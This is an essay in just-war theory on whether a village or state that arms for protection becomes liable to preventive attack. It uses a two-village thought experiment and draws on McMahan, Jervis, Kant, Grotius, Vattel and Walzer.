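# Can building defensive capacity make a defender liable to preventive attack?

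## What is being asked, and what does "liable" mean?

Most people accept that a person, a town or a state may arm itself against those who would harm it. But arms acquired for protection can usually be used for other purposes, and neighbours may come to fear them. Moral philosophers and theorists of war ask whether such fear ever entitles the neighbours to strike first, and in particular whether someone who arms only for protection can, by doing so, lose the moral right not to be attacked.

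Suppose two villages share a valley, and no lord, court or constable has authority over both. Two autumns in a row, bandits come over the pass and raid the upper village, burning barns and killing several people. The upper village responds by building a watchtower on the ridge and an armoury full of spears and crossbows, and forty of its young people begin to drill in the evenings. Nobody there means the lower village any harm. But the two hundred people of the lower village own only a few hunting bows, and they can see the tower and count the spears. Forty armed neighbours could take the lower pastures whenever they liked, and in a year or two nothing in the valley could stop them. Some in the lower village want to go up at night, kill the twenty guards who sleep in the armoury, and burn it while they still can.

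The question is whether the lower village may preventively attack the upper village. The upper village is the *builder*, an agent that acquires capacity for a protective purpose. The lower village is the *neighbour*, an agent that the new capacity could harm and that must decide how to respond.

### Four justifications for killing

The night raid involves intentionally killing the guards, which needs a justification. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan says there are at least four possible justifications: the victim deserves to die, has consented to die, is liable to attack, or must die so that others escape something much worse.

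Desert is irrelevant to preventive attack. A person who deserves death, if anyone does, has lost his right not to be killed and has given others a reason to kill him even if doing so achieves no further good. A preventive attack aims to stop future harm rather than punish a past wrong, and McMahan thinks it close to incoherent to call that retribution. If the lower village had an old murder to avenge, it would have a case for punishment, but what the armoury might make possible next year would have no bearing on that case.

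Consent does not make defenders legitimate targets of preventive attack either. Some philosophers, including Thomas Hurka and Yitzhak Benbaji, argue that soldiers consent to become legitimate targets once a war has begun. But McMahan knows of nobody who thinks soldiers consent, by enlisting, to a surprise attack in peacetime while they are on their home base and threaten no one. By agreeing to fight bandits, the guards did not consent to their neighbours killing them in their beds.

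Most of the argument depends on liability as the justification for attack. In McMahan's sense, a person is liable to attack when he has acted in a way that forfeits his right against it, where the attack is necessary for a certain end and proportionate to that end. The loss of this right is limited. A man who comes at someone with an axe, meaning to murder her, is liable to lethal force if nothing less will stop him, but not if she can bolt the door. He is never liable to attack just because someone dislikes him. Liability therefore differs from desert, since harm to a liable person has to achieve something (or be an unavoidable side effect of achieving it), whereas those who believe in deserved harm may regard it as an end in itself.

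The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self Defense* notes that philosophers disagree about exactly what being liable to a harm means. The definition here includes necessity, but one could instead hold that the axeman loses his right outright and that needless force against him is wrong for some other reason. The difference is small for the lower village, because on either view the killing is wrong if a gentler means would work.

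The remaining justification is the *lesser evil*, which McMahan calls a necessity justification. The victim has done nothing to lose his right and still has it, but the need to avert a much greater harm overrides it. McMahan gives an example in another essay, *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*. Doctors find that a five-year-old has a combination of genes whose carriers have a greater than 99 per cent chance of becoming serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. The child has committed no offence. McMahan allows that society may perhaps lock him away for life, as it would quarantine a carrier of disease. Doing so would still wrong him, and society would owe him compensation, perhaps including considerable efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible.

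Whether an attack would wrong the guards affects what they may do in response and what they are owed afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderous attacker has no standing to complain of defensive harm, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. Someone harmed as the lesser evil may complain and claim compensation, and some philosophers add, more controversially, that he may resist by force. If the guards are liable, they ought not to kill the raiders in self-defence, but if they are not liable, they may well be entitled to, even when the raiders are acting for the best.

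The number of lives also matters differently under the two justifications. Suppose that twenty armed men set out to murder a family of four. The family may kill all twenty if necessary, because people who are liable may be killed even if they far outnumber the people they threaten. Now suppose that the family can save itself only by starting a rockslide that will block the attackers' road but crush some uninvolved shepherds. Since the shepherds are not liable, the people saved must outnumber the people killed. McMahan traces this requirement to a moral asymmetry between killing and letting die. If the family needs the shepherds' deaths as a means of saving itself, and so kills them intentionally, the saved must *substantially* outnumber the killed, though McMahan gives no ratio.

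In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) argues that liability and lesser evil are at root both forms of proportionality, a relation among the same moral variables. But he holds that the relation differs between them and works under different conditions, so on his account the two are not interchangeable.

The night raid shows how hard the lesser-evil standard is to meet when the danger is uncertain. Suppose the raid will certainly kill twenty innocent guards, and there is a one in ten chance that the upper village would otherwise kill all two hundred people below it. Even if the raid is sure to work, the expected number of lives saved is twenty, the same number it kills. Because the raiders kill intentionally, the expected number saved must substantially exceed the number killed, so the raid fails the standard. McMahan draws the same conclusion for states. The harms of a preventive war are close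 to certain and the harms it might avert are speculative, so without liability only a near-apocalyptic danger could justify one.

So if the lower village has a case, it almost certainly depends on the guards or their commanders being liable. But liability comes from what a person has done or is doing, and a preventive attack aims at a threat that does not exist yet. McMahan does not think this rules out liability to preventive attack, since people who are planning a wrongful attack have already done something, but nobody in the upper village is planning one.

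### Prevention, pre-emption and evidence

McMahan calls force against an attack in progress simply *defence*, force against an imminent attack *pre-emptive defence*, and force against a feared future attack that is not imminent *preventive defence*. A strike against the forty is pre-emptive if they are forming up on the lower road with torches, but preventive if they are drilling on their own green and might march in some later year. Public usage often blurs this distinction. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States claimed a right to act "preemptively" against threats whose time and place were uncertain. On these definitions, it was claiming a right to preventive force but using the less disputed term.

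It is less obvious why imminence should matter morally. McMahan regards it mainly as evidence, because an attack about to begin is usually far more probable than one that somebody might launch next year. But the connection is loose, since an attacker in mid-swing may repent or suddenly fall ill, while a distant attack can be close to certain. He imagines that you have an illness that will leave you completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy has told you that he will kill you then, and you have read the plan in his diary. The police think you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. No attack is imminent, yet if killing him now is the only way to survive, it seems justified. The case has to be extremely contrived to remove every alternative and nearly all the doubt, and the lower village has plenty of both.

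One of his explanations for the legal ban on preventive self-defence is that domestic law can forbid a frightened citizen to strike early partly because the police and the courts are there to protect her. The villages in the valley have no police or courts to protect them, so this reason for waiting does not apply. But the lower village can still send someone up the road to talk, and the *necessity condition* requires it to try, because that condition rules out an attack where some less harmful means would avert the threat.

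Derek Parfit distinguished several senses in which an act can be wrong, and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who held the beliefs that the evidence decisively supports, supposing that those beliefs were true. Justification can also be fact-relative or evidence-relative, and the two can differ when the evidence is misleading. If a skilful forger plants orders for a massacre where the lower village will find them, the village's raid may have an evidence-relative justification but no fact-relative one.

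The distinction applies to builders too. Suppose instead that the upper village's elders secretly plan to seize the lower pastures, and a young woman joins their watch in good faith. Joining was right on her evidence but wrong on the facts. McMahan holds that only fact-relative justification shields a person from liability, so her good faith spares her blame but does not make her immune. Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, argues instead that a person is liable only if she has violated the norms that apply to her given her evidence, and the young woman has violated none. McMahan's view makes rights depend partly on luck, which many people find hard to accept. Strawser's view protects the recruit, but it leaves the lower village with only a lesser-evil justification for resisting her, even though the village may also be blameless and is about to lose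 its pastures.

### Why the lower village is afraid

Only the bandits in the original story are wicked, yet a raid is still being prepared. Political scientists call this predicament a *security dilemma*, a term from Herz (1950), *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. The paper describes groups that live side by side without belonging to any higher unity. Each worries about attack and gathers power to be safe. Its power makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst in turn, which reinforces the competition.

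Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Householders mostly avoid this problem because bars on their windows alarm only burglars, but states often cannot. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large threatened any country with a coast, trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. Even leaders with good intentions cannot bind their successors. The lower village may trust every elder now on the upper village's council and still worry about who will replace them.

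Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. This affects how many arms each side needs to keep up with the other. If defence has the advantage, the lower village can answer forty new spears with perhaps twenty, the upper village can answer those with ten, and the rivalry dies down. If attack has the advantage, each side has to outdo the other. The balance also determines whether it is better, with the arms both sides already have, to strike first or to wait behind a wall.

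The other variable is whether arms for defence can be distinguished from arms for attack. Statesmen debated this at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that some cases were clearly on one side or the other even if no precise line could be drawn. Jervis broadly agrees with Simon, and his main test is mobility: fortifications and warning systems cannot occupy anyone's territory. The watchtower is defensive by that test, but the armoury is ambiguous, since its spears can be used against bandits at the pass or carried down the valley to attack.

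Combining the two variables gives Jervis four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm, and may act, as aggressors do | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
| **Defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently, and aggressors give warning | Doubly stable |

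The valley, with thatched roofs below and torches above, sits near the top left. Jervis places Europe before 1914 close to the same corner, but because its leaders had misjudged their own weapons. They believed that attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming one. He argues that if they had understood the technology, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. A fear can therefore be sincere, widespread and shared by experts, and still rest on a mistake about what weapons can do.

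Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes that the dilemma varies in this way. He argues that great powers always face it and almost always compete as a result, and that the structure of international politics explains this better than the balance of attack and defence. If the same is true of villages, the upper village could do little to calm the lower one by building towers instead of armouries. On both accounts, parties who want no conflict can still seriously fear each other.

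This theory explains what causes attacks, but it can easily be misread as justifying them. Jervis describes the French government of 1799, which sought no new conquests but believed that only an offensive could protect what it held. Unless its neighbours could offer another route to safety, he writes, France "had to go to war". Here "had to" refers to strategic pressure. The balance of attack and defence could not decide whether the soldiers in the path of the French armies had lost any right by being there.

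### Three separate questions

Another of Jervis's examples helps to separate three questions that the lower village's hotheads treat as one. A policeman in a dark alley meets a suspect who appears to be holding a weapon. Jervis thinks that the security dilemma accounts for many of the shootings of innocent people in such encounters, though he allows that racism may also play a part. Suppose that the officer shoots and the object turns out to be a torch. The first question is whether his fear was *reasonable*, which depends on what he could see and how carefully he looked. The second is whether his shot was *excusable*. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the agent deserves the usual blame, and panic or duress may supply one even if the fear was foolish. The third is whether the man with the torch had *lost his right* not to be shot. That depends on him, and people don't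 lose that right by holding a torch in an alley.

People can also be liable to an attack when their attackers have no excuse for it. In the version in which the elders are secretly planning to seize the pastures, the lower village might attack them because a fortune-teller advised it. The villagers' fear would be unreasonable and their attack reckless and without excuse. But if killing the elders was the only way to stop them, and was proportionate to what they intended, then on McMahan's account the elders were liable and the attack did not wrong them.

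In the original story, the lower village's fear is reasonable enough, and a court might be lenient with a frightened raider. But neither fact shows that the upper village's guards have lost their right not to be attacked. To show that, the lower village would have to point to something the upper village has done, and so far it can point only to an armoury, a tower and forty people drilling on a green.

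## Can growing stronger be a wrong in itself?

The lower village might reply that the upper village has already wronged it with the armoury, the tower and the drilling, even without threatening anybody. On this view, an agent wrongs its neighbour by becoming able to crush it. If so, the upper village has committed a wrong before any guard sets foot on the lower road, and a case for liability can start from that wrong.

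European jurists and philosophers argued about this between the 1590s and the 1790s, usually with Spain, France or the Ottoman Empire in mind. They asked whether a state had a just cause for war. That question is closely related to whether particular guards have lost their right not to be attacked, but it is distinct, because a ruler may give his neighbours a just cause while the sentry at his gate has done nothing. The older theologians held that only an injury could give a just cause, and much of the later dispute is about whether strength could count as an injury.

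### Just fear

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, stated the older view in the 1530s, that the only just cause for war is a harm somebody has already inflicted. He saw war as a way of doing justice on a wrongdoer whom no court could reach. He allowed anyone to resist an immediate attack, but he held that a rival who had merely grown stronger had done nothing that called for justice, so fear of that rival gave nobody a just cause for war.

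In *De Iure Belli* (1598), Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who became professor of civil law at Oxford, argues for what he calls defence on grounds of expediency, "when we make war through fear that we may ourselves be attacked". Some jurists held that the law should recognise a fear only if it was evident and present. Gentili thinks such definitions from private law are unsuitable for states. He instead borrows Cicero's line that every man ought to have the privilege of fearing what he chooses.

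Gentili also argues that powerful and ambitious rulers accept no limits and eventually attack everyone. He thinks it is better to stop men from becoming too powerful than to look for a remedy afterwards, and at one point he says that being able to do harm is enough. Writing while England was at war with Spain, he calls for a common front against the Spaniards and the Turks, both of whom he accuses of plotting universal dominion. He does not want to wait until they take up arms. His model is Lorenzo de' Medici, who kept the peace in Italy by making sure that no state outgrew the rest. Gentili's examples therefore involve ambition as well as strength, though some of his maxims would apply to strength alone.

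Gentili's argument about fear doesn't help the lower village, because it applies equally to the upper village. If the lower village's people may fear whatever they choose and act on it, the upper village may fear a night raid and burn the lower village first. Gentili could accept that result, because he thinks a war can be just on both sides. He compares war to a duel or a lawsuit, in which each party may have a plausible claim and the outcome decides between them. Vitoria had already pointed out that if both sides are in the right, neither may lawfully kill the other. He thought that what people call a war just on both sides is usually one in which one side is honestly mistaken and therefore excused. Even if a raid is just in Gentili's sense, then, the guards may have lost no rights.

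Francis Bacon (1624), in *Considerations Touching a War with Spain*, set a stricter test for when fear justifies war. Bacon, a philosopher and former Lord Chancellor, was trying to persuade the future Charles I that England had good grounds to fight. One of his three grounds was the recovery of the Palatinate, a German territory that England's enemies had seized. The other two were fears for England's government and church, which he defended as grounds by arguing that "wars preventive upon just fears are true defensives". Roman lawyers had recognised only fear that would move a steady man. Bacon applied their test to public affairs, requiring fear that would move a steady senate. He excluded "light jealousies" and "apprehensions afar off", and required clear foresight of imminent danger.

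That standard is much narrower than Gentili's privilege of fearing what one chooses, but Bacon's examples soon depart from it. He praises the Roman consul who told the people that Philip of Macedon had already decided on war and that they could choose only whether to fight in Macedonia or in Italy. He repeats Demosthenes' joke about untrained boxers who cover the spot where the last blow landed. Then he commends rulers who never let a neighbour gain the power to hurt them, whether by approaching their borders, enlarging its dominions or blocking their trade, and who at the first sign of it would "buy it out with a war". By this stage Bacon no longer requires imminent danger and justifies war mainly by a neighbour's growth.

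Bacon also relies on Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athens frightened the Spartans and compelled them to go to war. Bacon reads this as describing a purely defensive war. But like Jervis's remark that France "had to" fight in 1799, it describes pressure on the Spartans, not the loss of any Athenian's rights.

### Kant on living without a judge

Gentili and Bacon explain why a state might be prudent to attack a growing power, but not why that power's growth would wrong anybody. Immanuel Kant gives a reason in §56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797).

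Kant holds that states relate to one another as individuals would without a government. A state that believes another has wronged it cannot sue, so it may pursue its right by force. Kant counts some threats as grounds for force too. If another state is the first to prepare for war, the threatened state has a right of prevention. If another state becomes formidably powerful, for instance by acquiring territory, the stronger state's position alone wrongs the weaker one, even before the stronger state has done anything, and in this lawless condition the weaker state may attack. Kant derives from this a right to a balance of power among all states near enough to affect one another.

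This reasoning comes from Kant's account of property and right. Suppose the lower village claims the pastures. Kant holds that nobody has to keep off what another possesses unless the other gives an equal assurance of keeping off what is his. Good character does not provide that assurance, because without a judge each party acts on its own opinion of what is right, and decent people disagree about boundaries and grazing. Once the upper village is irresistible, the lower village keeps its pastures only as long as the upper village thinks it should. Kant had already concluded in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a neighbour who lives beside me without any common law injures me by that condition alone, even if he has never touched me, and that I may require him to enter a lawful condition with me or move away.

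So the claim depends on the absence of a common authority. If a magistrate settles in the valley with enough constables to enforce a judgment on either village, the lower village can take a quarrel about the pastures to the magistrate, and the upper village is no longer judge in its own case. The forty spears then wrong nobody, just as a strong man doesn't wrong his weaker neighbours by being strong, and the night raid becomes an ordinary crime. A council that could only talk would change much less. Most real arrangements are between the two, and §56 gives no measure of how much authority is enough.

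It also matters who is keeping the valley lawless. If the lower village proposes a joint court and the upper village's elders refuse, the elders are insisting on judging for themselves what they owe their neighbours, and Kant's complaint against them is serious. If the elders propose the court and the lower village would rather raid, the complaint applies to the lower village instead. If nobody has proposed a court, both villages share the fault. Kant says that people who intend to stay in a lawless condition do one another no wrong when they fight, but that they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to stay in it. It is hard to conclude from this that the upper village's guards are liable while the lower village's archers are not.

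Two years before he wrote §56, Kant had also condemned the policy of attacking growing powers. In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, he tests political maxims by asking whether a state could announce them without defeating its own purpose. If several small states declared that they would jointly attack any neighbour that became formidable, even one that had injured nobody, the growing power would attack them before they could combine. The declaration would bring on the danger it was meant to prevent, so Kant concludes that the maxim is unjust. Similarly, if the lower village in the valley had announced its policy in the spring, the upper village would have doubled the guard or marched on the lower village.

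One way to reconcile the two texts is to read §56 as stating what lawless states may do to each other, and the appendix as showing that no secure rights can rest on such permissions. On that reading, a villager who appeals to §56 does have a real permission, but it applies in a lawless condition that Kant thinks both villages have a duty to leave.

### Strength without intention

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius takes the opposite side. In *Defense of Person and Property*, a chapter of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he starts with individuals and insists that the danger must be immediate. Someone who sees an assailant seize a weapon with evident intent to kill may strike first, because "immediate" covers a short span of time, not just a single instant. But someone who discovers a plot to poison him, or to have him condemned on perjured evidence, may not kill the plotter, because he has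 time to frustrate the plot. Grotius maintains the ban even where killing looks like the only escape, because he presumes that the law will offer some remedy. McMahan's case of the patient whom the police think deluded directly challenges that presumption.

Grotius loosens the rule for states because there are no police between them. He holds that sovereigns may punish wrongs as well as repel them, and infers that they may act against a remote aggression as well as an immediate one. Suspicion of a neighbour's intentions, in his view, justifies armed precautions and even what he calls indirect hostility, though not open war. But he rejects a neighbour's growing power as a ground for attack. He concedes that such an attack might be expedient but denies that it could be just, and calls the contrary doctrine "repugnant to every principle of equity". He adds that human life never offers full security,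 and that the remedies for uncertain fears are providence and defensive precaution.

A later chapter, *On the Unjust Causes of War*, considers a case much like the watchtower, in which a neighbouring country builds fortifications on its own soil, or secures a stronghold that might one day be used to do harm, and no treaty forbids it. Some writers thought this a just ground for war. Grotius replies that the worried state may build fortifications on its own territory, but can justly attack only if it is morally certain that its neighbour has both the power and the intention to harm it. "Morally certain" then meant sure beyond reasonable doubt, though short of proof. In the fuller translation excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, he requires "not only Forces sufficient, but a full Intention to injure us".

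Grotius also gives the Chauci as an example of a strong people who wrong nobody. Tacitus had described them as a populous German tribe with plenty of horses that could field armed men at short notice, but invaded no one, provoked no wars and kept its reputation in peacetime. Grotius admires them, whereas on Kant's principle in §56 the weaker tribes around them would have had a complaint. Grotius also mentions Sparta's fear of Athens, which Bacon had offered as a model of defensive war, but he does so while explaining how states hide their real motives behind respectable pretexts.

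Writers on war still use Grotius in this way. Reichberg and Syse (2025), in *Preventive war is wrong*, appealed to him when they argued that the attacks on Iran in June 2025 failed a moral test. The drawback of his rule is that a weak state must rely on its own defenses, and some states cannot build them quickly enough or make them strong enough.

### Power and will

In *Of War*, the third book of *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel tries to address that worry without abandoning Grotius. He holds that a state that grows through good government, inheritance or free election only exercises its rights. But he also says experience shows that dominant powers seldom leave their neighbours alone when they can oppress them with impunity, and that a state that waits for proof may lose the means to resist. He concludes that an increase of power, "alone and of itself", gives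 nobody a right to attack, because power threatens an injury only when the will to injure accompanies it.

He then makes the will fairly easy to establish. Since power and the inclination to abuse it so often go together, neighbours may take the first appearances as a sufficient indication. Proofs of injustice, greed, pride or ambition make a state an object of suspicion, and if it is about to become formidable, its neighbours may demand securities and fight if it hesitates to give them. How far they may go depends on the stakes. In Vattel's phrase, the right to obviate a danger is "in a compound ratio" of its probability and the greatness of the evil, which means that one multiplies the two:

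right to act against a danger ∝ probability of the evil × size of the evil

If there is a one in ten chance that the upper village will kill all two hundred people living below it, the expected number of deaths is twenty. If there is an even chance of a brawl over grazing that would kill four people, the expected number is two. The massacre is less likely, but the threat of it supports a much stronger right to take precautions. Vattel says that if the loss would be slight, a nation should wait until it is certain of being threatened, but if its survival is at stake, its foresight "cannot be extended too far".

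The formula leaves out the people the precaution would harm, such as the twenty guards whose deaths counted against the night raid under the lesser-evil standard. It can therefore guide a village that already has grounds to treat its neighbour as a threat, but it cannot establish that those grounds exist. Strength also raises the ratio by itself, because a stronger neighbour could do greater harm and, according to Vattel, would probably be more inclined to do it. The stronger the neighbour, the less evidence of ill will the frightened party needs. Vattel's principle still requires some evidence, but anyone eager for war will find that requirement easy to meet.

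Vattel defends acting on less than certainty with the example of a stranger who levels a musket at him in a forest. He does not yet know that the stranger means to kill him, but waiting to find out would give the stranger time to fire, and he thinks no reasonable moralist would deny him the right to act first. Most people would agree, because the stranger has pointed a loaded weapon at a particular person, a single movement would complete the attack, and nobody else is there to help. Shooting a stranger who merely carries a musket through the forest would be murder, even though he could kill just as easily a moment later. A neighbour whose armoury is filling up is more like the man carrying the musket. The example therefore shows that one may act on strong probability against an attack that seems to be under way, but not that one may act against growing capacity.

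Vattel's other example is a true case of prevention. In 1700 the childless Charles II of Spain left his throne to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Vattel first imagines that Charles had named Louis himself. Each kingdom could already govern and defend itself without the other, so he thinks the rest of Europe could reasonably have presumed that they were uniting to dominate, and Louis's record would have brought that presumption close to certainty. Here Vattel infers the will to dominate from power that a state does not need for protection. Under the same test, we would compare the upper village's forty trained fighters with the number needed to stop the bandits at the pass. If ten could hold it, the village would have to explain the other thirty, though forty does not seem excessive after two raids that killed several people.

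The actual outcome was less alarming. The throne went to Louis's grandson, but the leading powers feared Louis so much that they would not accept even that. They fought from 1701 until the peace treaties of 1713 and 1714, which left the grandson on the Spanish throne. He kept it, and Vattel admits that the allies' policy had proved "too suspicious". This admission is damaging because he had chosen the episode to illustrate sound judgment on probabilities. The allies had plenty of evidence of Louis's ambition and still overestimated the danger. A defender of the allies could answer that the war exhausted France, and that the treaties let the grandson keep Spain only on condition that the two crowns never united, so the danger may have passed because the allies fought. If that is right, the episode shows how hard it is to tell, even afterwards, whether a preventive war was necessary.

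Vattel thinks weaker states seldom have to choose between attack and ruin. If a formidable power commits even a small injustice against anyone, all nations may join the injured party in weakening it, and he suspects that no state has ever grown remarkably without giving them such an occasion. If it commits no injustice, the others may still form alliances against it and trade with one another on better terms than they offer it, since everyone is free to grant favours. His confidence fits the Europe of dynastic marriages and disputed duchies better than it fits the valley, where the upper village has grown strong by its own work on its own ridge and has injured nobody.

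### The law since 1945

Modern international law is close to Grotius on the narrow question of whether growing stronger justifies an attack. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 preserves the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. States and lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 permits force against an imminent attack, but its wording does not support force against a neighbour that has merely acquired more weapons.

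In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, whom the United States had trained and armed. The United States had also mined Nicaraguan harbours. One of its reasons was Nicaragua's military build-up, which it considered excessive and took as proof of aggressive intent. The Court declined to assess that allegation (paragraph 269). It held that no rule of international law limits the level of a sovereign state's armaments, except rules the state has accepted by treaty or otherwise, and that this applies to all states. Grotius had made the same exception for fortifications that a treaty prohibits. The Court expressed no view on the use of force against an imminent attack, because neither party had raised the question.

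The ruling concerns law, and a legal rule may be stricter than morality for good reason. If any state could invade another for having too many tanks, every invader would claim that justification. But the Charter also bears on Kant's argument, because it gives the Security Council a kind of authority over such disputes. The Council may act against a threat to the peace before anyone has fired a shot, so a frightened state can appeal to it. How much this weakens Kant's case depends on which state is growing stronger. Each of the five permanent members can veto action by the Council, so when the formidable power is one of them, or one of them protects it, its neighbours are not much better off than the lower village.

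### Testing both views in the valley

If strength alone wrongs the weak, the upper village must either wrong its neighbours by arming or stay weak and lose people to the bandits each autumn. Any agent that is stronger than those around it and answers to no common authority would also wrong them, however it behaved. If the lower village burns the armoury, it may well become the stronger of the two, and the upper village's survivors would then have the same grievance against it that it had against them.

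Strength is also relative, so the upper village could become formidable without doing anything if a fever killed half the people below. If strength alone is a wrong, the guards would then be closer to losing their right not to be killed because other people had fallen ill. That is very hard to reconcile with the idea that liability comes from a person's own conduct. Kant could reply that the wrong lies in staying outside a common law, and that strength only makes staying outside it more dangerous to the weaker party. This version of his claim is more plausible, but it means the upper village's fault is staying outside a common law rather than having an armoury.

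If the upper village's strength never counts against it, the difficulty falls on the lower village. Suppose a raid would probably succeed this autumn and might succeed next autumn, but by the third autumn nothing could work. The upper village's elders are peaceful today, but if their successors turn hostile in the fourth year, the lower village will have evidence of their intention too late to act on it. Grotius would tell it to train forty of its own people, and Vattel would add an alliance with the next valley. Those are good answers where defence is easy, but among thatched roofs, where it is hard, they would probably set off the arms race that Jervis describes. At some point the advice amounts to accepting a risk, as Grotius openly admits.

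It doesn't follow that the lower village may kill the guards in the meantime. The risk falls on it unfairly, but an unfair risk is not yet something the guards have done. The upper village's strength does justify many responses short of killing. The lower village may count the spears, build a wall, look for allies and press the upper village to accept a judge. Kant's argument, the best one on the side of the frightened, leads to the demand for a judge, but killing twenty people in their beds would not create a common authority over both villages. If the elders refused to discuss such an authority while they kept adding to the armoury, the lower village could then complain about something they had done.

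## What must a builder have done before others may strike it?

If the upper village's guards march on the lower village next spring, they may well be liable to attack then. But the lower village wants to kill them this autumn. Liability depends on conduct, so the grounds for it must already exist this autumn.

### A sufficient threat

The American political theorist Michael Walzer proposed an influential test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that a state need not always wait until an attack is imminent, because an enemy can put it in serious danger before any troops move. In his view, a state may strike first when it faces a *sufficient threat*. This requires that the other side has shown an intent to injure, that it is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger, and that waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

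The lower village meets only part of this test. Waiting increases its risk because the upper village grows stronger every month, but nobody there has shown any intent to injure the lower village. The forty are drilling to fight bandits, and Walzer did not count the ordinary preparations of an arms race as a threat unless they broke some agreed limit. It would be different if the elders declared that the lower pastures were theirs by right, the guards began practising night marches down the lower road, and snow was about to close every route help could take.

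Preparation can be hard to identify even at close range. Huntsman's *Just Strike* (2018) is a master's thesis for military commanders that draws on Walzer's criteria. In one of Huntsman's examples, a soldier in Afghanistan sees a man digging beside a road that coalition convoys use. She thinks he is planting a bomb, but she can't see clearly and no convoy is coming. American rules of engagement would let her fire if the digging showed hostile intent, while British, French and German rules require an immediate threat. Huntsman proposes that commanders define imminence by when they must decide, regardless of when the attack would come. A commander may strike first only if she justifiably believes that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, that her last chance to avert the attack is about to pass, and that striking is proportionate given the moral risks. The lower village's last chance is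 a year or two away, so the village fails this test too.

Walzer's test addresses when one community may fight another, but it doesn't settle whether the particular people who would die in the first strike have lost any right. Walzer saw this difficulty. He wrote that if a state goes to war over merely prospective hostility, its critics can always say that the soldiers it attacked were "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". McMahan quotes this remark and tries to work out when the critics' claim is true.

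### Intending a murder, or only considering one

The enemy of the patient who is about to become paralysed has worked out a plan in his diary, so he has already begun to prepare the murder. McMahan then changes the case so that the enemy has no plan and has only decided to kill the patient and told him so. McMahan thinks the patient may still kill the enemy if nothing else would work, and that the announcement matters only as evidence. Forming an intention is a mental act, so the enemy has done something that makes the patient much more likely to die wrongfully. The five-year-old with the dangerous genes may be just as likely to kill someone, but not because of anything he has done.

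McMahan's later essay goes further by considering a man who is still deciding whether to commit murder. The objective probability that he will kill his victim was close to zero before the idea occurred to him, and is 10 per cent while he considers it. (Objective probability depends on the facts, not on what anyone believes.) McMahan holds that even considering a murder is blameworthy. If now is the only chance to intervene, he asks, why should an innocent person bear a 10 per cent risk of being murdered so that the man who wrongfully created the risk can be spared?

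The 10 per cent risk makes McMahan's argument harder to accept. Ten such men would, on average, commit one murder between them, so killing all ten to prevent it would mean killing about nine who would have decided against murder. McMahan does not require the people saved to outnumber the liable people killed, so this does not refute him. But he does require the risk to be high enough to make killing proportionate, and someone who accepts the argument at 90 per cent may reasonably reject it at 10. A 10 per cent risk more plausibly justifies disarming the man, or locking him up until the danger has passed.

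One objection to striking so early is that people change their minds. A man who intends on Monday to commit a murder on Friday may repent on Thursday, and killing him on Monday takes away that chance. It seems to treat him as a faulty machine rather than a person who could still choose well. McMahan replies that the intended victim should not have to run a much higher risk of murder to give the man time to reconsider. The example assumes that either the man dies or his victim remains in danger. The man wrongfully created that situation, so justice requires that the harm fall on him. In *Comment on Michael Doyle’s Tanner Lectures*, McMahan adds that people can usually change their minds right up to the decisive moment, and that waiting that long would make effective defence impossible.

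The reply is convincing if Monday is the last opportunity to act. If the victim could post a guard at her door and wait until Friday, she could give the man a chance to repent without losing much, and the necessity condition forbids killing him on Monday. McMahan admits that in practice nobody can detect a bare intention and that less harmful means are usually available. He writes that if we had an "intentionometer" that infallibly detected intentions and measured their strength, the moral and legal position of preventive defence would be profoundly different.

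This means the upper village's elders might become liable in a single evening, by resolving to take the pastures and kill anyone who resisted, or perhaps just by debating it seriously. The armoury matters indirectly, because it makes such a resolution more dangerous. If the village owned only three spears, the same resolution would barely change anyone's chance of dying.

A lesser offence can also make someone liable. McMahan imagines a man with a history of violent, jealous rages who is about to leave for a year's military service overseas and is convinced that his wife will be unfaithful while he is gone. He has not attacked her yet, but he is drunk and menacing, and he holds her captive by threatening to beat her if she leaves the house. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him. But she also has good reason to fear that he will kill her before he goes, and he is responsible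 for part of that danger because the captivity keeps her within his reach. McMahan thinks the captivity and the danger together could justify her in killing him while he sleeps.

The offence must be a wrong that could in principle justify defensive action, and it must make the man responsible now for a greater risk of unjust attack later. If he had only lied on his tax return, that would have no bearing on whether his wife could kill him. McMahan leaves open whether some weaker connection would be enough.

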